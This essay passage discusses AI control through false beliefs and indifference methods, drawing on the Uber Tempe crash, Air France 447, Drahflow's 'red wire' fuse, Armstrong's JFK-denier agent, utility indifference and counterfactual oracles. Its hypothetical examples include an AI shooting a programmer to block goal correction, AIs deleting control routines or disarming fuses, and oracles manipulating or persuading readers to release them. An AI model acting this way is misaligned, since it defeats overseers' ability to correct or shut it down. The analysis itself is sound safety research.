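The design defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, as it began to do in Tempe 0.2 seconds before impact.

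Uber introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes violently for hazards that don't exist endangers the people in it and behind it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. That record gives the worry some support, although cars get hit from behind for many other reasons.

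The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the design's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. When the sensors first detected her, the car was roughly 110 metres away. Braking then at 2 m/s², less than a third of the permitted maximum, would have stopped it in about 100 metres.

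### What the software could not predict

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had no built-in assumption that they would cross.

The final report adds that if the software kept classifying somebody as a pedestrian, it might predict a crossing path from the person's observed velocity, even far from a crosswalk. The zero was therefore not absolute, but the software could have predicted her path correctly only by classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never did.

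Evidence that she was crossing had no effect under the labels the software did give her. It kept her labelled as a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it could build up a tracking history. At walking pace she would have moved about a metre and a half sideways in that time, yet once the software had a history, it predicted that the bicycle would follow the left lane. Even the final alarm came from detecting that she was already in the car's lane, not from recognising that she was crossing.

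For a Bayesian agent, this would be a case of model misspecification. The agent that was certain of its shutdown link settled on one wrong diagnosis and became more confident in it, whereas the car's software kept reclassifying the object. The repeated changes were a sign that the available classes fit the object badly. A more cautious design could have slowed the car for any object whose classification kept changing.

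There was also plenty of evidence outside the software that people might cross there. The central reservation had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, and a brick pattern that looked like a path. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch of road, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound lanes, so people on foot were comparatively rare. That would justify a low prior for meeting one, but not a prior of zero.

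### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that she had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and braked only after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision.

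The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

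These findings suggest the design also assumed that the operator would be watching. Delaying braking for a second is reasonable if a person is ready to brake. Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. But the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely used its recordings to check whether operators followed the rules.

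The design also included little backup if the operator looked away. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Uber changed most of this after the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and raised from 5 to 20 m/s³ the limit on how fast deceleration could increase. Volvo's safety systems now stayed on. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and monitored the operators' attention in real time.

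When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, it found that the new version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun controlled braking with more than 4 seconds left. This is encouraging, but Uber was simulating a crash it already knew about, and the new version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. That weakens the original case for the delay, but by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph.

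### The stall warning of Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, the airspeed readings became unreliable at 2:10:05. The probable cause was ice crystals blocking the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

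An aeroplane stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, the angle of attack, becomes too steep for the wings to produce enough lift. To recover, the pilot must reduce the angle, normally by lowering the nose. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aeroplane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

The A330's stall warning is mainly a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall" and a chirping sound. It starts when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold. But if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat all the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning can't sound.

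The designers chose this rule because the sensors need enough moving air to measure the angle properly, and without it they could set off spurious warnings. Ignoring the sensors is sensible on a runway, where an aeroplane often moves slowly and cannot stall. The mistake was to treat a low measured speed as proof that the readings were useless, even in flight.

By the time this mattered most, the probes had cleared of ice. The aeroplane was falling with its nose up and an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, so air no longer entered the probes from the front and they gave very low readings. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped about three seconds after the captain returned from a rest break. It kept starting and stopping for the rest of the flight, although the aeroplane never left the stall, with every valid angle-of-attack reading at 35 degrees or more.

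When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions, he reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. The warning in effect penalised lowering the nose, which was the correct action, so a learning agent given this signal as its reward would have learned to stay in the stall.

The BEA did not list the 60-knot rule among the causes of the crash. It found that the interruptions certainly added to the captain's confusion, but that by the time he returned it was "doubtless already too late" to regain control. The larger problem was that neither co-pilot had mentioned the warning or identified the stall during the 54 seconds when the warning worked properly.

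The BEA offers several possible reasons for this. Another alarm was sounding at the same time, and no visual display confirmed the stall. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's inputs, may have been showing the co-pilot nose-up commands. He may have thought the aeroplane was flying too fast. He may also have shared the common belief that this type of aeroplane could not stall. That was true while the usual protection worked, but he may not have fully realised that this protection had been lost. A pilot with this belief would naturally dismiss the warning as a false alarm, as crews in earlier incidents had done.

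The 60-knot rule may also have done harm near the beginning. The first stall warning sounded only briefly, shortly after the autopilot disconnected, although the co-pilot's inputs should have kept it going for several seconds. The BEA attributes this to the drop in measured airspeeds, some of which fell below 60 knots. Its list of causes includes early, brief warnings that the crew could have taken for false alarms. If the rule, which was meant to prevent false alarms, helped cut the first warning short, it may have made that warning seem false.

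The BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require a review of how stall warnings work in flight when measured speeds are very low. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2014* (2015) mentions that improvements to stall warning design were under way. EASA's current certification rules (*CS 25.201 Stall demonstration* and the sections that follow it) require a stall warning, once it begins, to continue until the angle of attack returns to roughly the value at which the warning started.

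A warning that stops at 40 degrees fails that standard. Certification tests might not reveal the failure, though, because the pilot slows the aeroplane gradually and recovers as soon as it stalls, so the angle would not normally reach 40 degrees.

### A missing hypothesis and discarded evidence

The stall warning could represent the right hypothesis, because it was built to detect stalls, but it failed when a rule discarded the evidence. The car's sensors provided 5.6 seconds of evidence, but its software did not include the possibility that an object classified as a vehicle or a bicycle was somebody walking across the road.

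A hypothesis missing from the model has odds of 0:1, and no evidence can change them. Discarding a reading is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Discarded evidence should therefore be the less dangerous of the two faults. Suppose that a Bayesian stall monitor has reached odds of 1000:1 in favour of a stall when its sensors become unusable. With no new evidence, the odds are still 1000:1, so the warning should continue. But the A330's warning depended only on current valid readings and went silent when there were none. Its silence could mean either "no stall" or "no valid reading", and the crew had no way of telling which. EASA's requirement that the warning continue ensures that earlier evidence of a stall still counts when the readings become invalid.

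An A330 cannot fly normally at 60 knots, so a reading that low in mid-flight means that either the measurement is wrong or the aeroplane is in serious trouble. If the monitor's design allowed for both possibilities, the low reading would strengthen the case for warning the crew.

The car had both faults, because it also discarded its tracking history. Correcting only one might not have been enough. If the software had kept a longer history but still had no crossing hypothesis, it could have gone on predicting that a bicycle would follow its lane, as it did for the second before it reclassified her as "other". It would have had trouble telling whether she was walking or standing still if it had a crossing hypothesis but no history.

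The two faults also call for different kinds of inspection. An engineer can find the 60-knot rule by reading the stall warning's logic, and can then ask what happens if the rule applies in flight. The assumption that pedestrians never cross between crosswalks does not appear in any line of code, so an engineer has to find it by comparing the program with what people do on the road.

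## A false belief installed as a safety device

Uber and Airbus built false assumptions into their machines by accident, but a designer might do so on purpose if an AI that acted on the falsehood would be less dangerous than one that knew the truth. The most direct proposal of this kind is *Fusing AI with Superstition*, a post by the user Drahflow on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Drahflow wants to make an AI certain that it has an easy way to wipe out humanity, when the method would actually destroy only the AI.

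### The red wire

The post begins with an AI whose programmer mistyped its goal as maximising the number of humans alive in a million years. Its trucks start running over people who will never have children, since they contribute nothing to the goal. When the programmer announces a correction, a robotic guard shoots the programmer, because a new goal would make the AI worse at achieving the old one. The AI's best plan may eventually be to collect DNA samples, kill everybody, gather resources for 999,000 years and then grow new people from the samples.

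Drahflow doubts that prohibitions could stop such a plan, because "human", "kill" and "freedom" are hard to define and the AI would have a very long time to look for loopholes. The proposal therefore makes killing humanity look easy to the AI instead of forbidding it. The designers give the AI a prior of 1 for the claim that putting 5 volts on a certain red wire will turn chosen parts of human DNA, wherever they are, into atomic fluorine and do nothing else. They also secretly connect the wire to explosives beside the AI's processors.

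An AI that decides to kill everybody should choose the wire, which seems to take far less effort than a war, and so destroy itself. An AI that wants people to live should leave the wire alone. The implanted belief is only about DNA, voltage and fluorine, so the designers don't have to define any moral terms. In *All of Drahflow's Comments + Replies*, Drahflow argues that describing the destruction of a region of space containing a human is never harder than describing a goal that makes an AI treat that region properly. Even if this is true, a description of the destruction may cover far fewer dangers than a description of the goal.

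It may not apply to the AI in the post. That AI needs its DNA samples to grow new people, and it believes the wire would turn the samples into fluorine too. So it would have no use for the wire unless it had already copied the DNA sequences into a computer.

Drahflow admits that the fuse does not cover accidental killing, such as the deaths under the trucks, or plans that keep people alive as frozen bodies or brains in vats. One remedy in the post is a second false belief that offers the AI a way to kill only 5 per cent of people. Commenters pointed out that the fuse could also fail if the AI wants to keep one human alive, or if it wants to turn people into paperclips and so has no use for fluorine. Another commenter argued that if designers knew exactly how an AI would go wrong, they could forbid that behaviour. This is too strong, because a prohibition has to cover every method of killing,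 while the fuse has to offer only one attractive method. But the fuse works only if the AI wants people dead, and many dangerous plans would kill them only as a side effect.

### Why 0.999 is not enough

Drahflow insists on a probability of exactly 1 because almost everything the AI learns about physics will count against the belief. If the probability started at 0.999, three experiments that each favoured an ordinary wire by a factor of ten would bring it down to about even odds. An AI would probably have run such experiments long before it was capable of killing everybody.

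The post also tells designers to guard against numerical errors. In the standard 64-bit format for storing numbers, the largest value below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. If a rounding error shifted the implanted belief to that value, sixteen such experiments would lower it to about even odds.

A commenter worried about the opposite error, that rounding might turn other beliefs into certainties. If a belief starts at even odds, its probability rounds to exactly 1 after about seventeen observations that each favour it by a factor of ten. The AI could then never correct the belief if it turned out to be false. Engineers can largely avoid this by storing the logarithm of the odds, which stays finite for any belief short of certainty. They can then use the format's special value for infinity only for the belief about the red wire.

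### What the AI does with contrary evidence

An AI that tries to transmute matter at a distance will keep failing. Drahflow expects it to consider three explanations: faulty sensors, a badly designed experiment, and an effect that exists only in this particular wire. After enough experiments, the third should become by far the most probable. The AI would then understand physics correctly everywhere except at the wire.

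A commenter replied that nobody could predict where the conflict between the belief and the evidence would cause damage, since that depends on the algorithm and on how the AI's beliefs connect. The example of the agent with the broken shutdown link supports this worry. None of the agent's hypotheses allowed for a harmless exception, so it concluded that a working sensor was faulty. Drahflow's AI does better only if its prior gives reasonable weight to the hypothesis that this one wire is special. It might also try to exploit the exception. Another commenter imagined it inferring that the laws of physics are different near the wire, building a free-energy machine there and touching the wire by accident.

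Others expected the AI to see through the trick. One linked to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, which argues that facts are so interconnected that a perfect lie is extremely hard to tell. Another noted that the AI could read the discussion online. Drahflow answered that the AI could know all about plans to fit AIs with fake wires, and agree that most such wires are fake, while remaining certain that its own is real. This is correct for a Bayesian agent, since the discussion is only more evidence, and evidence doesn't change a belief the agent is already certain of.

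The same stubbornness prevents the AI from repairing its own mistakes. A commenter doubted that humans could write a faultless program, even after decades of checking, and wanted the AI to be able to find the faults they missed. Drahflow replied that it could still repair everything else, such as the software that runs its sensors, and that a prior it could repair would not be a true prior. Drahflow calls the fused AI broken, but thinks a broken AI may be better than one with a dangerous goal and no fault to stop it. This is reasonable if the designers implant exactly the belief they intended, but the AI will defend any error they make in that belief just as firmly.

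### Keeping the belief in place

Bayes' rule can't remove the belief, but the AI might stop using Bayes' rule. One commenter pointed out that the AI might find a more efficient way of reasoning and carry over only some of its beliefs. Drahflow hopes it would keep this one, since any AI that knew how to kill humanity would regard the knowledge as useful.

Drahflow acknowledges that the AI might also pull out the wire to build something else, or move its program to computers all over the world. He therefore prefers a software version, in which a routine called "terminateHumanPercent" does nothing. To switch the AI off, the designers add a second false belief, that a routine called "generateUtility" produces an unimaginably large amount of whatever the AI is trying to maximise.

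That second belief cannot be used to tell a hostile AI from a friendly one, because either would call the routine at once. The designers would therefore have to insert the belief after the AI had turned hostile, but the AI in Drahflow's story shoots people who try to change it. A self-improving AI might also delete both routines, since their contents would look arbitrary. The post's suggested remedy requires a definition of "knowing", which Drahflow concedes is much harder to write than a description of voltage in a wire.

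### The cost to a friendly AI

An AI that cares about people would see the red wire as a terrible hazard. Commenters thought the AI would remove the wire, disarming the fuse, and then spend enormous resources keeping the wire away from any voltage. If a meteor were approaching, the AI might worry less about the impact than about damage to the wire's shielding.

If the AI estimates the chance of an accidental voltage at one in a million per year, and a voltage would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is about 8,000 a year. The AI should then be willing to spend as much on guarding the wire as on any real programme that would save 8,000 lives a year.

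The belief can also become dangerous as the world changes. One commenter imagined a future in which everyone has moved from their biological bodies into a simulation run by the AI. Destroying human DNA would then harm nobody, so a well-meaning AI that needed fluorine might make some DNA, apply the voltage, and blow up itself and everyone in the simulation.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) lists four requirements for a deliberate weakness of this kind. Designers must be able to implant it, it must last, it must make the AI fail in certain rare situations, and it must do little harm in ordinary ones. The red wire does poorly on the last requirement because a friendly AI would have to guard it every day.

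One of Casper's own candidates is the belief that the AI is living in a simulation whose operators will switch it off if it misbehaves. This belief falls short of certainty, and Casper expects it to drift if nobody ever intervenes. It should drift fastest in an AI that is willing to test it. An AI that behaves well expects no intervention whether or not it is in a simulation, so it learns little from being left alone. But if an AI starts at 99:1 in favour of a simulation and thinks the operators would punish a small misdeed half the time, each unpunished misdeed halves the odds, and after seven it thinks it is probably not in a simulation.

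### The assassination denier

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on controlling AI by changing its beliefs or its reward, used a thought experiment to show how the effects of a false certainty can fade. In it, an agent assigns zero probability to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy.

If this agent had been in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. Just after the shooting, it would have decided that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and the body belonged to a double. As the evidence mounted, it would have concluded that a vast conspiracy was hiding Kennedy's survival. It would have seen the popular conspiracy theories as part of the deception too, because they all agree that somebody killed him. *When Rituals Fail* describes similar reasoning in people who blame a failed rainmaking ritual on somebody who broke a taboo.

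The agent would then try to expose the conspiracy and fail every time. It would learn to expect failure, because such skilful conspirators would presumably remain skilful. After a very thorough investigation, a miracle might seem more likely than such a perfect conspiracy. For example, the agent might conclude that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded from natural causes at that moment. After finding no other miracles, the agent would settle on a single one that left no physical trace and could never happen again. From then on, it would make almost the same predictions as everyone else.

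### How long the change takes

Suppose, for example, that the agent assigns probability 0 to Kennedy really having been assassinated, one in a trillion to a miracle, and the rest to a conspiracy. Each attempt to expose a conspiracy fails with probability 0.5 if there is one, and is certain to fail if there was a miracle, because then there is nothing to expose. Each failure therefore doubles the odds of a miracle relative to a conspiracy. An ordinary agent, which knows that Kennedy was assassinated, always expects the next attempt to fail.

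| Failed attempts | Probability of a miracle | Chance the next attempt fails | The same, if the conspirators' skill is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.9996 | 0.98 |

The agent's predictions hardly change for thirty attempts, then become almost normal within the next twenty. The starting figure of one in a trillion is arbitrary, but it matters little because making a miracle a thousand times less likely delays the change by only ten attempts.

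In the last column, the agent is unsure how good the conspirators are and initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n failures, it expects the next attempt to fail with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its predictions improve much sooner, but it has little reason to believe in a miracle, because an extremely skilful conspiracy explains the record almost as well. It would consider a miracle more likely than the conspiracy only after about a trillion failures. Armstrong's agent can therefore start behaving normally long before it stops believing in the conspiracy, if it ever does.

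Data on real secrets suggest how much an agent could learn just by waiting for somebody to talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed scandals to estimate the yearly chance that any one participant gives a secret away. The estimates run from about 4 in a million, for the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM, to about 245 in a million, for flawed forensic work at the FBI. If N people each have a yearly chance p of leaking, Grimes gives the probability of exposure within t years as

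L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

With 5,000 conspirators and the highest leak rate, a secret survives a year with probability 0.49, so a year of silence is about as strong evidence as one failed attempt in the table. Oddly, the formula's answer depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weekly steps, which lower the same secret's probability of surviving a year to about 0.30. With the lowest leak rate, the probability is 0.98 either way.

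The agent would need between 23 and 39 years of silence at the highest rate, and nearly 1,400 years at the lowest, before it considered a miracle as likely as a conspiracy. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, so real secrets may leak faster, but an agent that only waited could still stay in the conspiracy stage for longer than anyone would use it.

### When the agent never settles down

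The denier becomes predictable because one of its false hypotheses makes the same predictions as the truth. In *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, Brody (2022) simulated learners without such a hypothesis. They received a noisy signal about a number that could be 1, 2 or 3. The number was 2, but the learners gave 2 zero probability and initially thought 1 and 3 equally likely. They quickly became almost sure of one wrong answer, held it for a while, jumped to the other, and kept switching indefinitely.

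Berk's theorem implies that this switching depends on a tie, although Brody presents it as the general result of giving the truth zero probability when several alternatives remain. The numbers 1 and 3 are equally far from 2, so the evidence favours neither in the long run and the odds move back and forth by chance. If the learners had to choose between 1 and 4, they would eventually settle on 1, and their predictions would stay wrong. A designer who wants a false certainty to become harmless therefore needs to know which other hypotheses the agent has.

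### Where a false certainty can still be useful

Armstrong's example suggests that a zero prior is dangerous at first, when the agent acts on it, and useless for control later, when the agent's predictions match everyone else's. Broadening the denial would not help for long. An agent that denied every assassination would eventually notice that leaders without guards tend to die of what it takes to be sudden miracles, and it would bring the guards back, but several leaders might die first.

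The red wire is different because its supposed effect lies in the future. The denier keeps receiving evidence of what followed the shooting, but an AI that never puts a voltage on the wire never sees what the wire does. It can accept ordinary physics everywhere else and still expect the wire to kill everybody, so the fuse could keep working for a long time if the wire and the belief both survive. Because it would never test the wire, a friendly AI would also never learn that it could stop guarding it.

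The do-nothing routine in the software version is more like the assassination. After the AI calls it, everybody is still alive, and the AI has to explain why. Drahflow expects it to keep trying in a near-endless loop. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports similar persistence in an experiment where artificial actors received a false statement from an outside source. Those that trusted the source kept acting on the statement, although their simulated world rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. Rejecting them kept the falsehood out of the world's accepted history but did not prevent the wasted effort. An agent that learns as the denier does might instead decide that people whom the routine has killed go on walking, talking and resisting exactly as before, and look for a method that stops them.

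By then an engineer could not tell from the AI's actions whether it still held the implanted belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a behavioural definition of belief from Ward and colleagues. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour cannot show whether it believes the claim. An engineer would have to inspect the prior directly to find the zero probability.

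False certainty is easier to justify in a system that runs briefly and then restarts from its original state. Armstrong's example is an oracle, a question-answering AI that is certain nobody will read its answer. Its operators reset it once somebody has read the answer, which erases the contrary evidence before the agent can adapt to it. The reset must also erase any notes the agent has left for itself, because it could learn from them in the next run. Each reset returns the agent to the stage at which it acts on the false belief, so that belief must not concern a hazard the agent has to deal with during the run.

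Permanent control requires much more, because the belief has to survive years of evidence and any changes the AI makes to itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a trap that does not depend on a doomsday belief. The designers place a button that pays a reward in a zone monitored by sensors, and set the penalty for entering the zone higher than the reward. An agent that cannot fool the sensors has no reason to enter, but one that can should go there first and press the button, which triggers a safety interlock, such as a shutdown. The designers leave the interlock out of the agent's planning model, so the agent has no motive to disable it beforehand. This trap gives a friendly AI no reason to guard the button, and it can catch a hostile AI that does not want to kill anyone.

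## Acting as if an event were impossible without believing it

A belief like the one about the red wire has to persist no matter what the agent learns, and it distorts the agent's other beliefs. A designer who only wants the behaviour that would follow from the belief may not need to install it. Two proposals aim for such behaviour while leaving the agent's model of the world accurate. One makes the reward constant in every world where a chosen event happens, so the agent has no reason to plan for it. The other changes how the agent makes decisions, so that it ignores its own influence on people and other agents.

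### A constant reward instead of a false belief

The shutdown link gave a small example of effective disbelief. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove the general result in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Theorem 13). An agent that thinks some event Z is impossible behaves identically to an agent that has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward, c, whenever Z happens, provided neither can affect the probability of Z.

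An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if it gets a fixed reward on heads, however it bets, because losing the bet then doesn't reduce its reward.

The proof is short. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a history h is a complete record of what the agent does and observes. The disbeliever deletes every history that contains Z and scales up the others so that their probabilities sum to 1. It therefore values a policy at

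V₁(π) = Σ R(h) P(h | π) / P(not Z)

where R is the reward and the sum runs over the histories without Z. The constant-reward agent keeps all the histories but gets c in those where Z happens, so it values the policy at

V₂(π) = c × P(Z) + Σ R(h) P(h | π) = c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V₁(π)

If the policy does not affect P(Z), then V₂ is V₁ times one constant, plus another constant, so the same policy is best under both. The proof requires P(not Z) to be above zero. If Z is certain to happen, V₁ is 0/0, and the constant-reward agent values every policy equally.

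Suppose, for example, that a flood has a probability of 0.3, and that a barrier costs 1 and prevents damage of 10.

| | Result if no flood | Result if flood | Ordinary agent expects | Disbeliever expects | Constant-reward agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.3c − 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −10 | −3 | 0 | 0.3c |

The ordinary agent gains 2 by building the barrier. The disbeliever expects only a loss from building, so it doesn't build. The constant-reward agent doesn't build either, whatever the value of c, because c adds the same amount to both options.

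As with the shutdown link, an engineer can still read the constant-reward agent's accurate probability of a flood and build the barrier without the agent's help.

The constant-reward agent's preference for doing nothing weakens as the forecast probability of a flood rises, from a margin of 0.7 at a probability of 0.3 to only 0.01 at 0.99. A perfect maximiser would still do nothing, but an agent that calculates approximately might build the barrier by mistake, or make any other choice that looks almost as good.

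The agent can also act on the disbeliever's mistaken inferences despite having accurate beliefs. Suppose a river gauge raises the alarm 95 per cent of the time before a flood, and 5 per cent of the time when there is no flood, always because of a fault. After an alarm, the constant-reward agent correctly puts the probability of a flood at 0.89 and the probability of a fault at 0.11. But its actions affect its reward only if there is no flood, which would mean the gauge is faulty. If a repair costs 1 and saves 5 when the gauge is faulty, the agent will order the repair, even though it believes the gauge is probably working. An ordinary agent would not, because the repair would save it only 0.55 on average.

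### Events the agent cannot affect

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same under every policy. The agent can learn about such an event but can't make it more or less likely.

The theorem needs this condition because otherwise the agent has a reason to care about c. Suppose the agent in the flood example could prevent the flood by opening a sluice, which would reduce its reward by 1. The disbeliever would see no reason to open it. But if c is −5, the constant-reward agent expects −1.5 from doing nothing and −1 from opening the sluice, so it opens the sluice. If c is 5, it expects 1.5 from doing nothing and 5 from a certain flood, so it would cause a flood if doing so reduced its reward only slightly.

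Designers therefore have to define the event carefully. The agent may be unable to affect whether the river rises above five metres, but it can affect whether water enters the town if it can build a barrier.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world. If the agent's model is wrong, the designer has to apply the method to that model rather than to the real world. An agent that wrongly believes it can change the weather has a motive to try, even though the weather is unriggable.

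Effective disbelief can also make an agent behave better. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half of the guests are old enough, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 each time it asks for ID. A human checks the ID of one guest in a hundred and, if the robot made a mistake, corrects it and fines the robot 1. The robot's best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per guest. Going by appearance would earn about 0.50.

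The designers then set the reward to zero whenever no human checks the guest. The robot still knows that checks are rare, but it acts as if every guest will face one. It now treats giving a wristband to somebody who looks too young as a two-in-three chance of a fine and a one-in-three chance of selling a drink. Refusing is better, so it decides by appearance. On these figures, the share of drinks that go to minors falls from about half to about a third. It falls no further because asking for ID lowers the robot's reward by more than the fines it expects for its mistakes.

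### Utility indifference

Armstrong had published an earlier version of the idea, which he devised to stop an AI from interfering with explosives meant to destroy it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, adds a correction to the agent's utility where the later theorem uses a constant. For any history up to the event, let A₁ be the agent's average utility if the event then happens and A₀ its average utility if it does not. In every world where the event happens,

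new utility = old utility − A₁ + A₀

The average is now the same whether or not the event happens. Armstrong proves that, until the event, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the event's probability.

In the flood example, an agent without a barrier averages −10 if there is a flood and 0 if there is not, so the correction adds back the full 10. With a barrier it averages −1 either way, so the correction is zero. The agent again does not build. Once the flood arrives, the correction is fixed, so the agent still prefers less damage to more and will start pumping out the water, whereas an agent with a constant reward would have no reason to do anything.

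Armstrong recommends attaching the correction to something like a quantum measurement, partly because the probability of its outcome stays constant. An agent may also be able to predict a less random event. If it becomes certain that the event will happen, A₀ is an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, so calculating it gives 0/0.

A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's LessWrong post on the method, commented that designers could get the same behaviour by setting the event's prior probability to zero. Armstrong agreed, but did not want an AI to believe impossible things. A highly intelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why, and then change it. It would also have to make sense of the event if it happened.

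Another reader suggested a possible loophole. An agent that is indifferent to dying could build a helper that enters a lottery and tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses. The agent has won in most of the worlds where nobody tries to kill it. If indifference makes it value death as highly as survival in those worlds, the plan looks as good as winning the lottery. Armstrong replied that the correction applies to one particular quantum event inside a detonator and compares only worlds with the same history up to that event. The lottery is over by then, so the agent counts a loss in full. The plan would work only if the agent could tie the event to the lottery result, which would mean the event could be rigged.

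### The oracle whose answer nobody reads

An oracle can influence the people who read its answers. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it may choose a forecast that comes true because people read it. A very capable oracle might also persuade its readers to release it.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an oracle that has no incentive to do either. A random device hides a small share of its answers. When the device hides an answer, which they call an erasure, no person ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. When the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

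Let F be the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. The reward after an erasure could be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Because the oracle gets zero reward when its answer isn't erased, its best answer is E(F | erasure), the value it would expect if nobody were going to read the answer. Zero is also the highest reward this scoring rule allows, so the oracle would rather have its answer read than erased, and it must therefore have no influence over the erasure device.

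Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecasts were erased, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read a forecast, it was partly self-fulfilling: the company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, if the oracle forecast 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8.

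An oracle rewarded for accuracy among readers would do best to forecast 10.5 for this company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The unread oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when its forecast was erased, but not when people read it, because the design trains the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The formula implies that the squared error among readers should settle at about 19 on average.

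An oracle that makes forecasts on the assumption that nobody will hear them may be exactly what people want for warnings. When it forecasts a disaster, people can try to prevent it, though they get no warning if the forecast is erased.

The oracle learns only from erasures. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about a hundred thousand questions to get a thousand training examples. Questions also need outcomes that a machine can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People should not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

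### Why the erasure must be random

If a designer rewarded the oracle whenever nobody read its answer, rather than only when the random device erased it, the oracle would optimise its answers for all the worlds where they go unread, whatever the reason. Suppose the device erases one answer in a million, while war prevents the operators from reading one in ten thousand. War would account for 99 per cent of the unread answers, so an oracle asked about next month's share prices would forecast them for a country at war.

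In *JFK was not assassinated*, the post about the assassination denier, Armstrong explains the requirement that assuming the message will go unread should hardly change the probability of anything that has already happened, though it may change what happens later. He suggests sending the message through a noisy wire, or making the erasure depend on a quantum event or a chaotic process. An erasure could then follow any past, so it gives no information about which one occurred. If the oracle can predict the apparently chaotic process, an erasure becomes evidence about the past again, and the design fails.

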